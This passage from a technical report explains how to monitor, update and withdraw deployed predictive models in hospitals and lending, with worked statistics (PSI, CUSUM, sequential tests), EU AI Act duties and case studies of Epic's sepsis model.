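A bin adds nothing to the PSI if its share has stayed the same, and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen. Suppose 50% of the patients in the alarm's training data were under 60, 30% were between 60 and 79, and 20% were 80 or older. The shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%. The youngest group adds −0.15 × ln(0.35/0.50) = 0.054, the middle group adds nothing, and the oldest adds 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.084, for a total PSI of about 0.14.

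By custom, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean that the model needs rebuilding. Potgieter and colleagues trace these thresholds to a 1994 example by Lewis, who did not connect them to any defined size of shift or allow for chance variation. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, counts a change as significant above 0.2, so it would class a PSI of 0.22 as significant, while the customary thresholds would only call for an investigation.

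The result also depends on how the user chooses the bins. If the hospital merged the two older groups in the same patient data, the shares would move from 50/50 to 35/65 and the PSI would be 0.09, which needs no action by the customary rule.

Sample size matters as well. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of cases. With ten bins and 50 cases, that is already about 0.18. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes and counted how often the PSI reached 0.25. With ten equal bins, they found:

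| Cases | No real change | A real change with a true PSI of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | almost never | 4.3% |
| 500 | almost never | 0.03% |

A bank that followed this rule for a portfolio of 50 borrowers would thus rebuild a sound model almost a quarter of the time. Potgieter and colleagues also object that large samples rarely trigger a rebuild after a moderate shift. This criticism seems less fair, because when the true population stability index (PSI) is 0.1, a precise measurement should stay below the 0.25 threshold. More importantly, nobody has shown that harm begins at 0.25. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes earlier proposals to replace the fixed thresholds with critical values that fall as the sample grows and rise with the number of bins.

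Those critical values fix the small-sample problem, but in large samples they make even a trivial shift statistically significant. With 1,000 independent cases and three bins, any PSI above about 0.006 would be significant. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose that the owner first decide how large a shift is tolerable, such as 5 percentage points in any bin, and then test whether the shift exceeds it. They show that, for a lender, this limit also caps how far the overall default rate can move. Suppose borrowers fall into five grades with default rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, which add up to 30%. If no grade's share moves by more than 5 percentage points, the overall default rate can change by at most 5% of 30%, or 1.5 percentage points. This holds only while each grade's default rate stays the same, so the limit does not protect against concept drift.

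### Following errors as outcomes arrive

Suppose the alarm's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, so it misses 6 deteriorations a day instead of 4. A single bad day proves little, because the daily number of misses varies by chance. The hospital can calculate how many deteriorations it needs for a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1]² ≈ 109

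At 20 deteriorations a day, the hospital needs between five and six days to collect these cases. It must then wait for the outcomes, which Kopanitsa put at one to three days for an alarm of this type. Detecting the same fall in a small group takes much longer. If two of the 20 daily deteriorations are in dialysis patients, the hospital needs almost eight weeks.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, lets the hospital look at every case as it arrives. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. It adds up small excesses over time:

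S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) reaches h.

Here x(t) is 1 if the alarm missed deterioration t and 0 if the alarm caught it. The allowance k is 0.25, halfway between the normal miss rate of 20% and the 30% that the hospital wants to detect. Each miss raises S by 0.75, and each catch lowers it by 0.25, but never below zero. At the normal miss rate, S drifts down by 0.05 per case on average and stays near zero. At the higher rate, it drifts up by 0.05 per case on average until it reaches h.

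The choice of h sets the trade between false alarms and delay. If deteriorations are independent of one another, the averages for the invented hospital are:

| h | Time between false alarms at 80% sensitivity | Time to detect a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 days | 3.5 days |
| 8 | 178 days | 6.4 days |
| 10 | 567 days | 8.4 days |

Doubling h from 5 to 10 makes the chart's false alarms about 20 times rarer but adds five days to the detection time. With h at 8 and the outcome delay included, the alarm would miss about 15 to 19 more patients than usual before the chart signalled the fall. If the hospital instead ran the 109-case test on successive blocks of cases, it would get a false alarm about every 109 days and need an average of about 136 cases, or almost seven days, to detect the fall. The CUSUM with h at 8 gives slightly fewer false alarms and detects the fall slightly sooner.

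### Running many checks, or checking all the time

A hospital will want to monitor more than one measure. Suppose it runs 50 independent checks a week, covering different inputs, wards and patient groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if nothing is wrong, it should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a week. The chance of a week without any is about 8%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the checks, so that each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The hospital would then get a false alarm about every 20 weeks. But it would need about 263 deteriorations to detect the fall in sensitivity, which would take 13 days instead of five and a half. The hospital would lose less by dropping checks that nobody would act on than by making all of them slower.

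Repeatedly testing the same growing set of data also raises the chance of a false alarm, which becomes almost certain with enough tests. If someone applies a standard two-sided test at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

Sequential tests allow continuous checking without this penalty. In one version, the hospital starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 after each missed deterioration and by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 after each one that the alarm catches. If the sensitivity is still 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often and however long the hospital checks. If the sensitivity is instead 70% from the start, the score takes about 110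 deteriorations on average to reach 20.

This test is slow to detect a late decline. During 100 good days the score shrinks to almost zero, and a later fall to 70% would take about three months to bring it up to 20. The CUSUM above avoids this because it cannot fall below zero. Apart from that floor, it is almost exactly the logarithm of this score on a different scale. The floor also means that a CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, and its owner can only choose how rare false alarms are. A sequential test therefore suits a limited period with a clear start, such as the first month after release, and a CUSUM suits open-ended use.

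### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A lender that has to wait two years for repayment data cannot use either method in time. It can try to estimate the model's accuracy without outcome data by using the model's own probabilities, as the hospital alarm illustrates. On an average day, the 65 flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 24.6%, so 16 of them are expected to deteriorate. The other 935 have an average predicted risk of 0.43%, so 4 of them are expected to deteriorate. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 16/(16 + 4) = 80%.

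If the probabilities are right for each kind of patient, the estimate also stays accurate under an input shift. Suppose the wards admit more patients with vague symptoms, and the expected deteriorations become 15 among flagged patients and 10 among the rest. The estimate falls to 15 of 25, or 60%, on the first day. A prevalence shift makes the stated probabilities too high or too low, so the hospital has to correct them first. It can often estimate the new prevalence from the changed mix of scores.

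The method fails under concept drift. Suppose a new infection makes patients with normal-looking charts deteriorate, so that 8 unflagged patients a day get worse instead of 4. The charts and the model's scores look the same as before, so the estimated sensitivity stays at 80%, but the true sensitivity is now 16/24, or 67%. No method that uses only charts and scores can fix this. If two hospitals had identical charts and scores but the infection had reached only one, any such method must give both the same estimate, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

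*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, makes the same point by describing concept drift as a change in a hidden variable. It adds that concept drift usually makes a model perform worse, whereas a change in the inputs or outputs may be harmless. Any error in the model's calibration also carries over into the estimates. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study in which seven models for predicting kidney injury kept ranking patients about as well as before, while their predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed rates. An estimate based on those probabilities would also have become less accurate.

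A lender can limit the danger by tracking early outcomes, such as missed first payments. Borrowers who miss their first payments are a small and unusual sample of those who will default, but their number can rise within weeks of a recession. A hospital could ask doctors to review the charts of 50 randomly chosen patients a week. Even a small random sample gives some information about how cases currently relate to answers, which no amount of unlabelled data can provide.

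### Trying it on chest X-rays

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring service for AI systems that read chest X-rays. They ran stored images from two British hospital groups, 898 from one and 564 from the other, through two commercial products to simulate routine use. Each site processed its images locally and shared only summary results. New results reached the service's dashboard in an average of 20 seconds. FAMOS tracked the images, the products' findings and how often human readers agreed with those findings, so it did not need the correct diagnoses.

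The service monitored its inputs by using a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measuring how far each list lay from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site. That count is not very informative by itself, because the researchers set the threshold slightly above the level that 90% of these same images stayed under, so the method would flag a little under 10% of almost any collection. About 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, most often a badly positioned patient. Without the same figure for unflagged images, it is unclear how well the method separates good images from bad ones.

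Luis and colleagues monitored the outputs with a CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's age and sex. They used a separate chart for each finding to test whether a product had begun to report it with twice or half the expected odds. They set each chart's limit by simulation to give about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study. Most findings stayed stable, but four charts gave a signal. One product reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two abnormalities of the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the centre of the chest. Chance alone would produce four signals on average among 80 such charts. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some signals may be false.

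At each of the two sites, four readers accepted or rejected the AI products' output on 18 images in each of ten sessions. Agreement with the AI stayed at about 72% at one site, while at the other the fitted trend rose from about 70% to 83%. Readers at the second site may have come to rely on the AI too much, or they may have learned when to trust it. We cannot tell which, because the study had no correct diagnoses to compare with. These readers were also junior doctors who fitted the sessions around their clinical work, while those at the first site were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside. No single reader's agreement changed enough to cross the limits on their individual chart.

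The study shows that such a service can run inside hospitals, but not that it catches failures. Nobody introduced a known fault to test whether FAMOS would find it, and some of the researchers worked for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform. The most useful lesson may have come from an accidental loss of data. The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the second site's records, so they could analyse the images and findings from only one site. A hospital investigating a death two months later would also find the raw data gone.

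Some health care organisations already monitor their AI systems routinely. Luis and colleagues describe a programme at the Mayo Clinic in the United States that checks its radiology systems daily, weekly and annually. It tracks how much staff use each system, how the system fails, whether its data have drifted and what users report, and it sends automatic alerts. Stanford and Unilabs, a European diagnostics company, also have monitoring programmes. But having a working programme does not prove that its alerts are accurate. Naveed and colleagues cite a review that found little evidence or practical guidance on how to monitor AI in health care.

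### Whether drift alarms are worth answering

Many engineers object that most drift alarms do not signal harm. Leest and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. One day the records show far fewer page visits from younger users, and the drift alarm goes off. The alarm would look the same for any of three causes. The shop may have started an advertising campaign for older customers, which is harmless. A competitor may have started a sale that changed how younger customers behave, so the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, so someone has to repair the feed.

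Arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose the hospital's 50 weekly checks produce 2.5 false alarms a week, and a harmful change happens once every 20 weeks and always sets off one alarm. Over those 20 weeks, staff would investigate 51 alarms, only one of which would point to a harmful change. They would probably stop examining alarms carefully long before that one came. Real but harmless shifts in the data would add more alarms, and Vela and colleagues found models that stayed accurate for years while their data drifted.

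The objection to drift alarms is right when they lead straight to a shutdown or retraining, but it is weaker when they lead to a quick check. An alarm that prompts a technician to spend ten minutes looking at the data feed can be worth having even if it is wrong nine times out of ten. If the feed is sound, a hospital can ask doctors to review a sample of recent charts, and change the system only if they find more errors. An owner who learns outcomes within days can rely mainly on those and use drift alarms to look for causes. A lender that waits two years for outcomes can't do this and has to accept more false alarms.

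Knowing more about a system's surroundings also reduces the number of alarms. A check that allows for more elderly patients every winter will not go off each December, and a shift in an input that the model barely uses needs no alarm. Leest and colleagues report that engineers often set such rules by personal judgement and record them only in chat messages or private notes. When those engineers leave, nobody can explain the thresholds they set. For each alarm, the owner should write down why it exists, what usually sets it off and what to check first.

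### The duty to monitor under the EU AI Act

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* sets out the European Union's legal duty to monitor high-risk AI systems after sale. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that sells the system, and not on the hospital or bank that uses it. The provider must have a written monitoring plan and actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk. It must be able to judge from the data whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and where relevant the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. Companies that already monitor their products under certain other EU laws, such as those for medical devices, may add what the Act requires to their existing arrangements. The Act does not prescribe a PSI, a CUSUM or any threshold.

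In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the laws listed in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives credit scoring as an example of an Annex III use and medical devices as an example of Annex I products. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

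It is less clear whether the monitoring duty has begun. The duty is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the duty as in force since that date for many of the products in Annex I. But under the duty, providers must check their systems against requirements that do not yet apply, so it can have little practical effect before December 2027 for credit scoring and August 2028 for medical devices.

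Systems already in use may stay exempt for longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore sell an alarm to private hospitals in early 2028 and avoid this duty by leaving the design unchanged, even though an unchanged model can become outdated. Other rules may still require monitoring, as they do for medical devices in Europe. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has a contract with the safety organisation ECRI, and banks have the supervisory guidance SR 26-2.

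## Updating, restricting or withdrawing a system

When monitoring suggests that a system has become less reliable, its owner has to find the cause before choosing a response. Suppose a laboratory that supplies data to a hospital alarm starts reporting in different units. Retraining the alarm would only produce a model that relies on faulty values.

### Finding the cause

The data feed is the quickest thing to check. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) lists changes that can shift laboratory data even when the patients are the same, such as new reagent batches and new analysers. The recorded outcomes can change too. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, the predicted probabilities for delirium and sepsis drifted away from the recorded rates. The researchers suspect,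 but did not test, that how hospitals code these diagnoses at discharge contributed to the drift.

| Cause | How the hospital can check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault: breathing rates arrive in the wrong field | Compare the feed with measurements at the bedside | Repair the feed and use the fallback until then |
| Changed population: a transplant unit opens | Compare errors on the new patients with errors on the rest | Exclude the unit from the operating limits; recalibrate if only the prevalence has changed |
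| Changed practice: doctors treat low blood pressure earlier | Compare outcomes before and after the date of the change | Retrain once there are enough records from after the change |
| Changed world: a new infection spreads | Ask doctors to review the charts of missed patients | Narrow the limits or withdraw the alarm until a model can learn the new illness |
| Faulty update | Run both versions on the same cases | Return to the earlier version |

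Returning to an earlier version helps only if the update caused the problem. It would not help with a new infection, because the older model was trained on no more cases of it than the current one. Withdrawing the alarm makes sense when it does worse on recent patients than the National Early Warning Score that would replace it, and nobody can repair the alarm quickly.

A system's measured performance can also fall because the system is working well. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model that stayed equally good while its alarms led to more and more effective treatment. When the share of patients receiving treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and the measured share of correct alarms by about 65%. An owner who relied on these figures might replace a good model.

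A hospital can check whether successful treatment explains a fall in measured sensitivity by counting deteriorations among patients without an alarm. If staff respond only to alarms, treatment does not affect these patients' outcomes. Successful treatment is then a likely explanation if the count stays at about 4 a day, but a rise means that something else has changed.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

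Suppose a pure prevalence shift raises the share of patients who deteriorate from 2% to 4%. The hospital can then correct the scores without retraining, by multiplying every patient's odds by the growth in the overall odds:

(4/96) / (2/98) ≈ 2.04

A score of 10% means odds of 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying the odds by 2.04 gives 0.227, which converts back to a probability of 0.227/1.227, or about 18%.

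The hospital also has to decide whether to raise its threshold. If nurses visit everyone with a risk above 10%, they will also visit patients whom the uncorrected model scored between about 5% and 10%. Raising the threshold to 18% would flag the same patients as before the correction, but nurses would then not visit patients at 15% risk, whom they would previously have seen.

The same correction misleads under concept drift. Suppose the rate rises to 4% because a new infection makes 20 more patients a day deteriorate, all of them with normal-looking charts. If each patient has the average risk of their group, the daily numbers are:

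| | Patients | Expected deteriorations, old scores | Expected deteriorations, corrected scores | Actual deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 65 | 16 | 26 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 935 | 4 | 8 | 24 |

The correction makes the flagged patients' scores wrong, although they were right before, and still captures only a third of the risk among the other patients. The hospital can detect the mistake by counting alarms. If only the prevalence had changed, alarms would have risen from 65 to 80 a day, because more patients would look ill. Here they stay at 65, while the sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%.

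### Learning from data that the system has altered

Retraining can correct for concept drift, but the new records may reflect what people did in response to the old model. If nurses prevent half of the deteriorations among flagged patients, a model retrained on these records will roughly halve its risk estimates for such patients. Some will then fall below the threshold, nurses will stop visiting them, and more of them will deteriorate. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals".

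Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues used data on 130,000 critical care admissions to simulate retraining a model after its predictions had influenced treatment, as Gotkine (2023) reports in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*. They required the model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag. After one round of retraining, the model had lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. Using one model can also distort the data for another. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that a new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if a model for kidney injury had already been in use. Because treatment was simulated, the losses in a real hospital may differ.

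The hospital can keep some outcomes free of the alarm's influence by hiding it for a random group of patients. Ansari and colleagues warn that this becomes ethically difficult once the alarm is part of normal care. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) notes that temporarily pausing the intervention also permits an unbiased evaluation. Simply adding treatment to the model's inputs can backfire because staff tend to treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger.

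Harm from a model is harder to notice when its measured performance holds up. If a model predicts that certain patients will die and doctors therefore withhold treatment, more of those patients will die and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses such cases.

Lenders have no repayment data on the people they turn away. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to Lending Club from 2012, of which 53,367 became loans. The lender issued no loans to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, so a model retrained only on accepted borrowers would have to extrapolate for nearly half of the applicants.

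Many lenders try to fill this gap by estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used a rare sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. They found that reject inference can improve a model only modestly, and that testing the model on previously accepted borrowers gives misleading results. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) cites an experiment by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) in which repeated retraining with such methods could raise accuracy while recall (the share of relevant cases that a model finds) collapsed.

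Scarone and Baeza-Yates suggest approving a few of the applicants whom the model would reject. In their experiments on three datasets, approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to show how severe the problem was, at almost no cost. Suppose a lender's model rejects 1,000 applicants a month and the lender approves 3% of them anyway. After a year it has made 360 such loans, and if 30% default, it can estimate the default rate to within about 5 percentage points. But the lender still has to wait to see who repays, and a loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower as well as the lender.

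### Updates that break cases that used to work

Even with sound data, an update can improve the average and make some cases worse. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, tested this on records of 78,475 emergency department visits. Their original model predicted hospital admission from triage data and vital signs. The update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had within three hours of arrival. They compared it with a model retrained on the old inputs, and counted how many of the patients who were later admitted had scores in the top fifth:

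| Admitted patients caught | Retrained on old inputs | With laboratory results | With laboratory results and separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Those without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |

Each test included about 889 admitted patients without laboratory results. The retrained model flagged about 167 of them and the updated model about 38. The updated model flagged fewer mostly because it had learned, correctly, that untested patients are less ill on average. Its probabilities for untested patients were closer to the observed rate than before, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem. At a second hospital, the share flagged fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

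A separate threshold for patients without results solved most of the problem, though not equally for everyone. Among Black patients without results, the share caught recovered to 11.7%, compared with 14.2% for the retrained model. The experiment used past records and predicted admission, so it does not show that the update would have harmed anyone. The loss was smaller for the more serious outcome of intensive care or death. A list of the top 5% caught 22.7% of the patients without results who had this outcome, instead of 30.7%, but each test included only about 24 such patients.

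*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) found similar losses in small open language models. One update raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test by 2.1 percentage points, but the new version gave wrong answers to 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly. Some of the old version's correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since it got fewer than half of the questions right. On school mathematics problems, the new version gave wrong answers to only 31 of the 1,196 the old one had solved. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version, but this gave a clear net gain in only one of three cases.

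### Releasing an update safely

A new version should first pass a test on a fixed regression set, a collection of past cases with known answers that developers never use for training. Running both versions on this set shows which answers have changed. Suppose a hospital's old alarm for patient deterioration catches 160 of 200 cases and the new one catches 164. The new version might catch 14 patients the old one missed and miss 10 the old one caught. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time, so there is little evidence of an improvement. Doctors can check the 10 new misses for common features. The hospital should also test recent cases, because an old set contains no examples of a new illness.

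Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, wrote release rules in advance and tried them on a model that predicts sepsis. The work supports predetermined change control plans, in which makers of medical devices agree future changes with the US regulator. Every new version had to be tested on the same 4,067 patients. The rules rejected a version if its sensitivity was below 65%, and required human review if it was below 66% or more than 1.5 percentage points below the first version's 72.3%. One version went to review at 70.2%. The rules then approved the next version at 69.7%, although this was lower, which suggests that owners should test their release rules as well as their models. The researchers chose the thresholds for illustration and introduced faults on purpose.

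Afdideh and colleagues also check the live model separately from the new version. In one of their staged failures, the new version failed the release rules while the live model was failing too. A hospital in that position would have no usable model and would have to switch to its fallback.

After the regression test, the hospital can run the new version in shadow deployment while nurses keep using the old one. Comparing their results tends to favour the new version. If only the old version flags a patient and a nurse then prevents the deterioration, the alarm will look false and the new version will look correct. Doctors should therefore review the cases where the versions disagree, without knowing which one raised the alarm.

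The hospital then introduces the new version gradually. If it starts with a quarter of the patients, about five of them will deteriorate each day, so collecting the 109 cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% will take about 22 days. A stop rule can catch larger failures sooner. For example, the hospital could decide beforehand to return to the old version if the new one misses at least 8 of the first 20 deteriorations, which would take about four days plus the outcome delay to collect. This rule would stop the rollout 87% of the time if sensitivity had fallen to 50%, but only 23% of the time if it had fallen to 70%. If sensitivity were still 80%, the rule would stop the rollout needlessly 3% of the time. Without a rule written in advance, people who have spent months on an update may explain away the early misses.

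Returning to the old version also takes preparation. Li and Plebani recommend keeping a locked copy of each released model, with a record of the data and software behind it. Rebuilding a model later may not give the same result. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a Scottish risk tool whose developers could not, for privacy reasons, take the trained model out of a secure data environment. They had to retrain it elsewhere but could not match the original training exactly, and they checked that the two versions performed similarly.

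An old model may also fail if the data feed has changed since the model was last used. Going back to old software made matters worse at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The hospital should practise switching back and check that the restored version gives its original scores on stored cases. It should also keep monitoring the system after any repair, because some fixes made in self-driving car recalls failed.

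### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

An owner can retrain a model at fixed intervals or when monitoring detects a problem. In their six-year simulation of emergency admissions, Williams and colleagues compared retraining every three months with retraining every six. The average error in the daily bed forecast was 4.5 beds with quarterly retraining, 4.0 with half-yearly retraining and 7.4 without retraining. The difference between the two schedules could have been due to chance. The error still grew over the years under both schedules, possibly because each retraining used all earlier records, which gave recent changes little weight.

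Retraining after an alarm can respond faster to a sudden change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a model for COVID-19 patients in New York that could quickly correct drops in its performance, but it needed automatic data pipelines that people had to maintain and monitor. The response also depends on the quality of the alarm. The detector in Afdideh and colleagues' study recognised every batch of 500 patients from a different hospital and gave no false alarms, but it measured only changes in the inputs. When an epidemic sets off the alarm, the hospital has few relevant cases for retraining. Two weeks of data would contain only a few hundred deteriorations, many of them affected by emergency treatment.

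For the invented hospital, it seems best to schedule a review every six months and to respond to alarms by investigating the cause rather than retraining automatically. A lender that waits two years to learn the outcomes of its loans has fewer options. If a recession begins, retraining every quarter would at first add only loans made before the recession, so the lender may have to restrict which applications the model decides long before it can retrain on loans made during the recession.

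## Hospitals and medical devices

Hospitals have to judge their AI systems by patient outcomes, which treatment has often changed, and results from one hospital may not hold at another. The usual safeguard is a nurse or doctor who sees the system's output and decides what to do. This protects patients from many errors, but it also tempts hospitals to buy systems on weak evidence, because people expect a clinician to catch the mistakes.

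### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' chief executive says its electronic record software serves 54% of patients in the United States. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score from a patient's record and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

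Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, independently tested Epic's model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They included all adults admitted between December 2018 and October 2019, a total of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations. They identified sepsis by criteria from two US government health agencies instead of Epic's own definition. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%), and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), according to counts reported by the US heart and lung institute, NHLBI. The model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, or about 6,900, and caught 843 cases, so roughly one alert in eight was correct. Its AUROC was only 0.63. It also rarely found cases that staff had not already noticed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

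Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model and had chosen a low threshold, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports. Tuning might have helped, but this study doesn't show how much. The threshold objection is weaker, because a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC, which measures ranking across all thresholds. Epic also pointed to research at University of Colorado Health, where the model was more accurate than the early warning score already in use, according to MedCity News (2021). Both findings can be true, because the model can perform poorly and still be more accurate than that score.

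The two sides also disagreed about what the model should predict. Epic had trained it on billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. A critic in the MedCity News article objected that the model had therefore learned to predict which patients a hospital would bill for sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, since the two sides define the onset of sepsis differently. But the researcher considered Epic's definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

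A definition based on treatment makes it easy to overrate a model. The model's first version used antibiotics as an input, and an order for antibiotics usually means a doctor already suspects an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a later study that used only data from before patients with sepsis received treatments or medical tests. On these data, the model was no more accurate than a coin toss. A hospital that tested the model on complete records would have missed this problem, because those records include signs of what doctors already suspected.

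### Alerts during the pandemic

The sepsis alert that the University of Michigan switched off in April 2020 was this model. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts across four health systems and lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 patient:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
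| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The absence of healthier patients would by itself raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. That number rose by 43%, and two weeks later it had reached 1,504 a day.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. However, hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, and it did not necessarily suit patients with a viral infection. Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, when nurses reported getting too many alerts. It acted on the number of alerts and on staff complaints,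 which were both available long before anyone could have measured the model's accuracy on the new patients.

### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses Sepsis-3, the current international definition of sepsis, and allows each hospital to retrain the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. All four had tuned the new version to their own patients. Staff saw its alerts while the old version ran silently in the background:

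| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Correct flags, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, but results varied widely between sites. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results. The model did worst at the two large specialist centres, where sepsis was most common and patients' illnesses were more complex. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern with the first version, in a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The study concluded that such models may be most useful where sepsis is rarer.

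Laboratory speed also mattered because Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores in a patient's first hour until a complete blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give a reliable score, and the study excluded them. If these patients count as missed, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

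Treatment can also distort the count of correct alerts. Under Sepsis-3, as the study applied it, a patient counts as infected only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. A false alarm that leads a doctor to order both can therefore look correct. In the invented hospital, treatment did the opposite, making correct alarms look false. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so this comparison cannot rule out a distortion that both versions share.

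Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, avoided this problem by testing the model in shadow deployment before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's scores with three official definitions of sepsis across 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition the US government uses to judge hospital quality, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition used for public health statistics. Under Sepsis-3, it fell to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before a doctor's first order for lactate, a blood test for suspected sepsis. The second version may therefore still rely on doctors' suspicions, though apparently not entirely.

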